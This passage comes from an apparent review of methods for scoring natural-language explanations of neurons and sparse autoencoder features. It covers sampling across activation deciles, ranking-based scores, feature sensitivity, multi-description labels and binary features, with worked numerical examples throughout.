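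*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) studies this problem more generally. It begins with the example of a neuron that fires on pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" covers two of the three active pictures, while "animal" covers all three but also the three inactive ones. The Jaccard index, which here measures the overlap between the active and the covered pictures, is highest for the right label, with 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

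"Pet" would also have the highest balanced accuracy here, because half of the pictures activate the neuron. But balanced accuracy becomes unreliable when activations are rare. Suppose 1,000 texts in a million activate a feature, and a label covers all of them plus 1,000 that don't. The label is twice as broad as it should be, but it still excludes 99.9 per cent of inactive texts, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, close to the perfect score of 1. Its Jaccard index is only 0.5.

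Oikarinen and colleagues ran this kind of test on real neurons by adding random inputs to a correct label until it covered twice as many inputs. Balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.001 for only 54 per cent of the neurons, while the correlation between label and activation over all inputs fell for more than 99 per cent.

A larger test set might not help. Drawing 100 inactive texts at random, as Paulo and colleagues did, gives only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of the 1,000 texts that the doubled label wrongly covers.

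### Scores that miss the middle of the range

The first large labelling project, by Bills and his colleagues at OpenAI, used a test that was even less likely to reveal a narrow label. They scored each neuron's label on ten extracts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Cunningham and colleagues used the same mixture for SAE features, with extracts of 64 tokens, so each feature's score depended on 640 tokens.

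In such a test, the strong extracts come from the same part of the activation range as the examples the explainer saw, and moderate and weak activations appear only by chance. The label "songbirds" could therefore score almost perfectly even if it missed half of what the feature responds to. OpenAI claimed only that labels scoring at least 0.8 account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

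Taken literally, the labels may not merit even this limited description. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing words that fitted each label, and collected texts on which the neuron fired. On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the words that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50 per cent of the words on which the neurons fired.

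Many of these labels were therefore both too broad and too narrow. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" at the start of another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Among the 300 neurons, labels with higher original scores did not do better in the new test (the correlation was −0.1). This is weaker evidence against the original score than it seems, because all 300 labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect. Neurons also tend to have several unrelated meanings, so labels for SAE features might do better.

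Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "2000 and 2001". The five strong extracts all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The error would show up only if one of the five random extracts contained "2001". If n is the share of extracts that do, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one extract in a thousand contains "2001", the test will miss the error 99.5 per cent of the time.

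Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed that top-and-random sampling makes overly broad labels hard to detect. When they doubled the coverage of correct labels, the correlation fell for only 60 per cent of neurons under top-and-random sampling, compared with almost all of them when they used every input. When they halved the coverage instead, top-and-random sampling usually detected the change. But they removed strong and weak inputs at random, whereas a label written from the strongest examples tends to keep the strong inputs and lose the weak ones. Their test therefore probably overstates how well top-and-random sampling detects narrow labels.

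Tests with human raters can have the same weakness. In many studies, raters look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects that this does not test whether the label also fits inputs that activate the neuron less strongly, or whether everything that fits the label activates the neuron.

Having a language model write new test sentences from the label solves only part of the problem. In a blog post, the research group EleutherAI considers the overly broad label "stop" from Gao and colleagues' example. A model given this label might write sentences with "don't stop" but none with "won't stop", so the test would cover only some of the relevant contexts.

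Cunningham and colleagues also scored labels on random extracts alone, using only extracts on which the feature's activation varied at least a little. The scores were much lower than with top-and-random sampling, as Bills and his colleagues had found for neurons. SAE features still scored higher than neurons and the other kinds of direction in the comparison, especially in the early layers.

The lower scores could mean that labels from the strongest examples explain the rest of the range badly, but some of the drop would occur anyway. Suppose that the scorer's guesses are equally accurate for strong and weak activations, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the true strengths in a top-and-random test have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is

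3 / √(3² + 1²) ≈ 0.95

If the random extracts contain only weak activations, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is

0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 0.45

The label and the size of the errors are the same in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note of their own results that large activations are rare, so a small random sample will usually contain none and the score will underestimate how well the label works. Scores from random samples alone are therefore too low to measure how much worse labels become when they are written from top examples. Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem by taking a fixed number of texts from each decile.

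### Ranking strong, medium and weak examples

Testing a label separately on each decile of activation strength can reveal that it misses weak activations, but if the test uses detection or fuzzing, the results won't show whether the label explains why some activations are stronger than others.

Zhang and Wang (2026) propose Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a score that tests whether labels capture differences in activation strength. For each feature, they sort inputs into low, medium and high activation. A language model then reads the label and one example from each group, and ranks the three examples by activation strength without seeing the actual values. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct. Random guessing would score 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

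They imagine a rare feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A small random sample would probably contain neither. The label "Socrates" would then appear perfect, because a scorer could answer "inactive" for every example and be right.

This is a good objection to testing on random text, but it does not apply to Paulo and colleagues' experiment, which always included 100 activating texts. If half of those were about Los Angeles, the label "Socrates" would not fit them. Even a test restricted to strong activations would reveal the error, unless the texts about Los Angeles activated the feature only weakly.

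Zhang and Wang also object to scoring methods that use ten intervals of equal width, because a single very high activation can push most of the others into the lowest interval. DAME avoids this by setting the boundaries according to how many activations lie on each side.

Their most direct evidence comes from 80 synthetic features. For each feature, they compared the correct label with one that was right about when the feature was on but swapped its high and medium activations. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, and a method that predicts strength in intervals did so for 67. On-or-off methods did so for at most 22, and they could hardly have done well because both labels gave the same predictions about when each feature would fire.

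Paulo and colleagues have a reason for using on-or-off tests. SAE features are so rarely active, they argue, that a predictor could capture most of the variation in strength by guessing zero when the feature is off and its average strength when it is on. For a rare feature, the share of the variance that this captures is about

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

where μ is the mean of the non-zero activations and σ is their standard deviation. The share is more than half only if the mean is larger than the standard deviation. In the earlier example of a "birds" feature with 900 activations at 0.5 and 100 at 4, it is about 40 per cent. The argument therefore works for features with fairly even activations, but not for those with many weak activations and a few very strong ones, which is the usual pattern.

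Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 features. They focused mainly on dominant features, which supply a large share of the total activation on an average input. The language model ranked all three examples correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent of the time for the rest. The gap is small but statistically significant, and it means the features that contribute most to the reconstruction tend to have slightly worse labels or less coherent activations.

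The overall level of the scores matters more than the gap when judging how well the labels explain weak activations. A language model that always identified the strongest example and guessed the order of the other two would score 50 per cent. Scores of 62 to 64 per cent are well above chance, but they could come mostly from recognising strong activations. Separate figures for high against medium and for medium against low would show whether the labels also explain the lower part of the range.

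DAME might also reward typicality even when the label's wording doesn't suggest it. Given the label "birds" and sentences about a robin, a penguin and a bat, a language model would probably rank them in that order, in line with how birdlike people consider each animal. This ranking would be correct if the feature's activation strength followed typicality, but if the penguin activated the feature more strongly than the robin, the label would get a lower score even if it correctly identified which texts activate the feature.

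*From Activation to Intervention* uses a simpler version of the task for images, in which a language model predicts which of two images activates a feature more. This version has 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and image model.

### When the feature is at fault

A label can also fail because the feature does not respond consistently to any kind of text. Suppose the strongest examples are all about songbirds. If the feature also fires on penguins, the label "songbirds" is too narrow, and a better explainer could fix it. If the feature does not fire on penguins but also fails to fire on many new texts about songbirds, the explainer may have described the examples perfectly, but the feature is unreliable. A different label would then help only if the songbird texts the feature misses follow a pattern.

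*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* separates the two problems by testing each feature without its label. For each feature, the study collected 15 short extracts: the ten that activated it most strongly and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. A language model read these and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activated it.

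The study applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and separately gave each feature an ordinary label score. Most features had high sensitivity, but a high label score did not guarantee it. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 (about 2 per cent) that fired on no more than a fifth.

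To test whether the new texts were simply poor imitations, annotators compared each one with a feature's known examples, without knowing where the text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of 24 texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. Poor imitations are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, although the sample is small and a person might miss a subtle pattern that the feature depends on.

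A few failures probably come from the method. Of eight well-labelled features that fired on none of the new texts, three may have stayed inactive because the relevant words came at the start of the text, where the language model had no earlier context.

Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. If a "robin" feature fires on robins in place of a more general "birds" feature, the "birds" feature will miss new texts about robins. Absorption may also help explain why average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, but the study did not test this.

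In early trials, the researchers gave the language model a feature's automatic label as well as its examples, and the new texts were less likely to activate the feature than those written from the examples alone. After reading samples, they suspected that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

These results apply to only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled, because the study excluded features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and those that often failed to activate on their own shortened extracts. The study also did not use activation strength on the new texts. Since the examples came mostly from the top of the activation range, a feature could have perfect sensitivity in this test and still respond unpredictably to atypical examples, such as penguins for a bird feature.

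Kim and colleagues built a tool, DECODE, to help people tell faulty features from faulty labels, because either could cause a low score. They attribute two kinds of failure to the SAE: features that split one concept arbitrarily between them, and features that fire on examples with no coherent pattern. They attribute another two to the explainer, which may overlook something in the form of the words, such as a shared prefix, or in their context, such as topic or tone.

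DECODE compares labels from three explainers and treats agreement as a sign that a label is reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence if the explainers all see the same strong examples, because they could all write "songbirds" for a feature that responds to birds in general. Kim and colleagues recognise that explainers may share biases, so they also compare three kinds of score and have a person inspect the examples.

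When a label covers only the strongest activations, the most useful examples to inspect are the weak ones it misses. If these are about less typical birds, such as penguins, ducks and ostriches, the explainer needed a wider sample, but if they have no recognisable subject, a wider sample would only have made the label vaguer.

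## Labels for the whole range, and features without a range

When a narrow label misses weak activations that have a recognisable subject, a longer label could describe them too. Several methods try this by giving a feature more than one description. A more drastic solution is to train features that can only be on or off, which leaves no weak activations to describe.

### A description for each range of strength

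La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, developed a method that describes a vision neuron's strong and weak activations separately. The methods they built on had looked only at the strongest 0.5 per cent of activations. Theirs works as follows:

1. Run the neuron over images in which people have marked objects, colours and scenes, and record its activation at every position in every image.
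2. Divide the non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups values so that each lies close to the average of its group.
3. For each range, find all the image positions where the activation falls within it.
4. Search for the combination of three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that best matches those positions.
5. Compare the five resulting formulas.

The measure of a match is the Jaccard index between the positions in the range and the positions that fit the formula.

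For a "birds" neuron, the formula might be "bird AND beak AND NOT water" in the top activation range, "bird OR aeroplane OR kite" in the middle and "blue OR grey OR sky" at the bottom. Oikarinen and Weng instead use a single formula, a weighted sum, for all activation strengths.

La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The table shows the average match in each range, the share of activations the formula covers, and how often the formula was what they call unspecialised.

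| Range | Jaccard index | Activations covered | Unspecialised formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| Middle | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

The formulas for the lowest range scored highest but were the least informative. Most were unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few appeared for many different neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, it produced formulas of this kind in every range. They concluded that the search defaults to these formulas when activations are random. A description of weak activations therefore has to do better than the one the same method gives for random activations, because a high score alone doesn't show that the description means anything.

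Above the lowest ranges, many neurons became more specific as activation rose. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Weaker activations also tended to lie around the object that produced the strongest ones. A bird neuron that followed this pattern might respond strongly to the bird and weakly to the sky next to it. Its weak activations would then reflect the bird's surroundings rather than less typical birds.

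Other neurons respond to unrelated concepts at different strengths, as neuron 368 does to windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that only about 15 per cent responded to related concepts in every range, though they warn that this judgment is subjective. SAE features may well be more consistent, since researchers designed SAEs to separate unrelated meanings, but nobody seems to have repeated the inspection on them.

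### Several descriptions, and examples of weak activation

Some newer methods divide a feature's examples by meaning instead of strength. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 texts that strongly activate a feature, sorts them into five clusters of similar texts and has a language model label each cluster. It also measures how similar the five labels are. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had earlier classed as possibly having a single meaning, the labels included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

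However, all 1,000 texts come from the top 1 per cent by average activation. A neuron is active on most texts, so five labels from that sample can still leave out nearly the whole range. For an SAE feature that fires on one text in a thousand, the top 1 per cent would include every activating text. But each cluster's label comes from its 20 strongest texts, so the labels could still leave out the weak ones.

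Having several labels also makes it easier to get a good score by luck. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tests a label by having a language model write texts that fit it, then measuring how often these activate the feature more than ordinary texts do. A score of 0.5 is chance. The best of a neuron's five labels scored 0.85 on average, but the best of five labels from other neurons still scored 0.65. Averaging over all five labels gave 0.65 for the neuron's own labels and 0.52 for labels from other neurons.

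Other methods test their descriptions while developing them. *SAGE* (2025) proposes several explanations of an SAE feature and refines them by repeatedly testing them against the SAE. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks the texts that activate a neuron into separate elements of meaning, clusters these elements and uses activations to improve the explanation of each cluster. Either approach could reveal that a "birds" feature also fires on aircraft, but neither is designed to explain why a penguin activates it less than a robin.

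Examples of low activation can help with that. In the two-image prediction task from *From Activation to Intervention*, guessing would be right half the time. On one set of bird photographs, the language model was right 62.8 per cent of the time with a text label, 66.3 per cent with the images that activated the feature most strongly, and 73.0 per cent when images that activated it weakly or not at all were added to these. On ImageNet, which has photographs of all kinds of things, adding low-activation images raised accuracy only from 74.7 to 76.9 per cent. Contrast is probably more useful for birds because the pictures have so much in common. The study did not test whether low-activation images also lead to better text labels.

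Many pipelines discourage labels that mention activation strength. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), the explainer must describe one general pattern in at most 30 words, without mentioning activation strength. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), the judge rates how specific a label is and may accept a list only if its items describe a single property. Under those rules, a label such as "songbirds and, more weakly, bats and kites" would probably score lower even if it were accurate.

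### Training the explainer on activations

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use activation strength to train the explainer itself. Their explainer reads no example texts. It receives the feature's decoder direction, which they add to its internal state at a placeholder word, and writes a label. Training has these steps:

1. Teach the explainer the task with existing labels from Neuronpedia.
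2. Have it write six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features.
3. Have another language model write four short texts that express each label, and run them through the original model. The label's score is the highest activation on any of the four texts.
4. Pair the label that scored highest with a worse one, normally the best of those that scored at least 15 per cent lower.
5. Adjust the explainer so that it becomes more likely to write the better label of each pair and less likely to write the worse one.
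6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 once with the improved explainer.

Measuring a feature's activation on a text written from its label catches labels that sound plausible but produce texts that do not activate the feature. For one feature, GPT-5 proposed third-person verbs ending in "-s", and a text written from that label produced no activation. The trained explainer proposed film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text with three such titles produced an activation of 12.44. Neuronpedia's highest recorded activation for the feature was 2.97.

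The reward favours extreme cases, however. Suppose that texts written from the label "birds" reach 9 and texts written from "songbirds singing at dawn" reach 12. The first score is 25 per cent lower, so "birds" could become the rejected label in the pair, even if it better describes everything that activates the feature, because the score doesn't reward a label for also covering penguins. He and colleagues noticed a related effect. When they had more candidates to choose from, the labels became better at producing strong activations but worse at describing how the feature changes the model's output. They conclude that optimising for maximum activation reduces broad accuracy.

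To measure how sharply a label separates strong from weak activation, they have a language model write five texts that should activate the feature strongly and five that should activate it weakly. The gap is

ΔA = A_high − A_low

where each A is the average, over five texts, of the highest activation in the text. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained explainer's labels gave 28.7 for the high texts and 0.5 for the low ones, a gap of 28.2. Neuronpedia's default labels gave 19.0 and 0.6, a gap of 18.4.

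The prompt, though, specifies low texts that are unrelated to the label, such as texts about tax law for the label "birds". The gap therefore measures whether the feature is on for texts that fit the label and off for unrelated ones. A_low is close to zero for every method at this layer, so nearly all of the difference between methods comes from A_high.

A test with people comes closer to measuring a feature's boundary. Three annotators each read labels for 50 features and chose between a text that strongly activated the feature and one with a similar meaning that did not activate it. On average, they chose correctly for 43.7 features with the trained explainer's labels and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's (guessing would give 25). This is good evidence that the labels exclude near misses but, like ΔA, the test includes no texts meant to activate the feature weakly. The method of He and colleagues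 could be extended to include them by asking for clear cases, weak cases and unrelated texts, then checking that the activations fall in that order.

### What a full label could look like

The table shows an invented label for the "birds" feature, which fires 1,000 times. Its maximum activation is 10, and 900 of its activations are below 2. No existing method produces labels in this form.

| Part of the label | Strength | Share of activations | Description |
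|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest cases | 6 to 10 | 3% | Songbirds, in text about their song, nests or feathers |
| What weakens the response | 2 to 6 | 7% | The bird does not fly or sing (penguin, ostrich), or the text mentions it only in passing |
| Near non-members that still fire | 0.3 to 2 | 30% | Bats, kites, gliders and empty nests |
| Too weak to read | Below 0.3 | 60% | No description does better than one written for random text |

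The claim in each row can be tested. For the first, a language model could write new texts about songbirds to check whether the feature's activation on them exceeds 6. The second row gives two reasons for a weaker response, so it needs two comparisons. One would compare "robin" with "penguin" in otherwise identical sentences, and the other would compare "robin" in a sentence about birdsong with "robin" in a sentence about a street name. If only the street name lowered the activation, the feature would track how much a text is about birds, not how typical the birds are.

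The third row needs texts about bats and kites that mention no birds. Researchers could also check whether these texts ever activate the feature more than texts about penguins do. The ranges in the table do not overlap, but those of a real feature probably would, and the label should then include the overlap.

The limit in the last row could be set with a version of La Rosa and colleagues' control. An explainer would label a sample of texts from each narrow band of activation strength, and a scorer would test the labels on fresh texts from the same band. The explainer would also produce dummy labels from samples of texts that do not activate the feature. The limit is the strength below which the real labels do no better than the dummy ones. The limit depends partly on the explainer, since a more capable one might find a pattern that this one missed.

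A limit of 0.3 excludes most of the activations by number, but they account for less than half of the total activation strength. If the 600 weakest average 0.15, they add up to 90 out of the earlier example's total of 850, or about 11 per cent. A reader of the label would know how much of the feature it describes, which a single phrase such as "songbirds" does not convey.

Writing and testing four descriptions takes several times as many language model calls as writing one, and sampling evenly across deciles already provides some of the same benefit. So a label like this makes more sense for a few features that matter to a particular investigation than for a whole dictionary.

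### Features that can only be on or off

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, made each feature either on or off instead of describing its range of strengths. They were concerned that the exact strength of an SAE feature might carry information that nobody can interpret. For example, in its top seven activation deciles, one feature in the small language model SmolLM2-135M fires inside Python documentation strings, which explain what a piece of code does. In the lowest three, it fires on a wide range of text that is not code. Its label, which was based on examples from all the deciles, describes special characters and symbols used for various purposes and does not mention documentation strings.

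Their binary version keeps k active features, like a TopK SAE, but sets each one's strength to 1. The reconstruction is then the sum of the active features' directions, plus an offset. A jump from 0 to 1 has no slope that can be used in training, so they calculated the adjustments as if the jump were a smooth S-shaped curve. Most of their results are for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same state.

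A binary feature adds the same amount to the reconstruction every time it fires. Suppose the state for a robin contains 9 units of the "birds" direction and the state for a penguin contains 3. A single binary feature can at best add 6 units to both, which is wrong by 3 each time. Two binary features could get both right if one added 3 units on every bird and the other added 6 more on robins. Binary features can therefore still represent a gradient by which of them fire, but this takes up more of the k available places.

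Quirke and colleagues compared binary with ordinary transcoders on 400 features, using labels written and tested on examples from every decile. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary features scored at least as well as the ordinary ones in fuzzing, at every layer and for every value of k. But the binary transcoders reconstructed the layer's output less accurately, and the language model made worse predictions when it ran on the reconstruction.

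Binarisation also produced features that fire very often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature was active on more than a tenth. The very frequent features tended to have low label scores. Quirke and colleagues looked at examples for one of them and found no pattern they could interpret.

A plain average hides this problem because it counts a feature that fires on half of all tokens the same as one that fires on one in a thousand. Suppose that a dictionary has 99 features that each fire on 0.1 per cent of tokens and score 0.9, and one that fires on 50 per cent and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.896. Weighted by how often each feature fires, it is

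(99 × 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (99 × 0.001 + 0.5) ≈ 0.57

With this weighting, the binary features lost their advantage on SmolLM2-135M, and the ordinary features did slightly better. Quirke and colleagues do not recommend binary features for most purposes.

Their results for a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, are more favourable.

| Label score (F1) | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.88 | 0.78 |
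| Detection, plain average | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The binary features do better on all four measures, even after weighting. This result comes from a single training run, whereas the results for the smaller model are averages over three, but it still leaves open whether the negative result would hold in larger models.

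The high scores may also overstate how well the labels describe the binary features. One feature with perfect scores had a label about the verb "search" and its variants, but it stayed inactive on several uses of that word. The test missed this because its non-activating texts were random.

Quirke and colleagues suspect, but say they cannot prove, that training moved the information in the weak activations into the very frequent features. They did not trace any information from one kind of feature to the other, and the frequent features could also be a side effect of the training method. If they are right, mixed meanings may be impossible to remove from a network's features, because removing them from one place makes them appear in another. They suggest next trying dictionaries with both binary and continuous features, since some concepts come in degrees and others do not.

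### Whether strength needs an explanation

The simplest argument for on-or-off labels is that researchers understand what it means for a feature to be active better than they understand its strength. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses SAE features to find topics in texts such as written answers to an economic survey. For this reason, it counts a topic as present if the feature has a non-zero activation on any token of the answer. The share of answers that mention a topic is then easy to interpret and to compare between groups. Carlson does use strength when writing the labels, having found that this improves them.

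But this choice gives a feature's weakest activations, which for the Arabic feature are mostly on non-Arabic text, the same weight as its strongest. It also makes long answers more likely to count. If a feature fires by accident on one token in a thousand, it will fire at least once in about 2 per cent of 20-token answers and 18 per cent of 200-token answers. A threshold above zero would reduce both problems, but choosing one requires some idea of what the activation strengths mean.

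The standard is higher for explaining how a model works. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue that a full account must show that a feature is active exactly when a concept is present, and must also either explain why the feature is as active as it is or maintain that the strength does not matter.

They tested the second option on small language models trained on Python code, in which as few as one connection in a thousand was non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they found the few units the model needed. These were neurons and other internal values, not SAE features. They then replaced each unit's value x with one of two learned levels, l and r:

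- l if x is below (l + r)/2
- r otherwise

If the levels for a "birds" unit were 0 and 5, the cut-off would be 2.5, so the robin's 9 and the penguin's 3 would both become 5, and the bat's 0.5 would become 0. Gao and colleagues introduced the step gradually during training and measured how much worse the model did on the task.

Models could still do many of the tasks when their units were reduced to two levels, though the results were noisy. With the number of non-zero connections held constant, larger models generally tolerated the change better. Activation strength is therefore unnecessary for some simple tasks. But some units could not be reduced to two levels, even though their strengths were easy to understand. One of these took three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

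The model uses these values to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. In a simplified example, one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.15 separates a plain list from a nested one. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model will probably close it with one bracket by mistake.

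Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this mistake on long nested lists, and that the errors track the unit's activation strength. They also made the model close a plain list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. The long nested lists also caused the mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. An on-or-off label such as "inside a list" would fit this unit's activations well but would not predict either error. Even a graded label, "depth of nesting", would be slightly wrong, because the strength measures something closer to the number of opening brackets per token.

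This shows that discarded degrees of activation can carry information that a model uses, at least for one unit and one task. Counting is a favourable case because depth is a quantity. No comparable demonstration exists for a category such as birds, where activation strength might reflect typicality or merely the wording of a sentence. La Rosa and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which an image classifier used several ranges of activation in its decisions, but those ranges often corresponded to different concepts.

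An SAE's activation strengths are partly arbitrary, which is another argument for on-or-off labels. Peng and colleagues showed that a "birds" feature and a "robin" feature can split the same state in different proportions without changing the reconstruction. An explanation of why "birds" is at 9 and not 6 on a robin might therefore describe the SAE rather than the model. This is a reason to study the total amount of the "birds" direction, but not to ignore amounts altogether.

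Researchers can settle this question separately for each feature. Gao and colleagues cite a standard called causal scrubbing, which requires two values that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable. To apply it to "birds", a researcher could set the total amount of that direction on "robin" to the amount usually found on "penguin", and vice versa, then check whether the model's predictions change. If the predictions stay the same across many sentences, an on-or-off label leaves out nothing that the model uses there. If the model starts to predict "swims" after "robin", the label needs to describe the difference.
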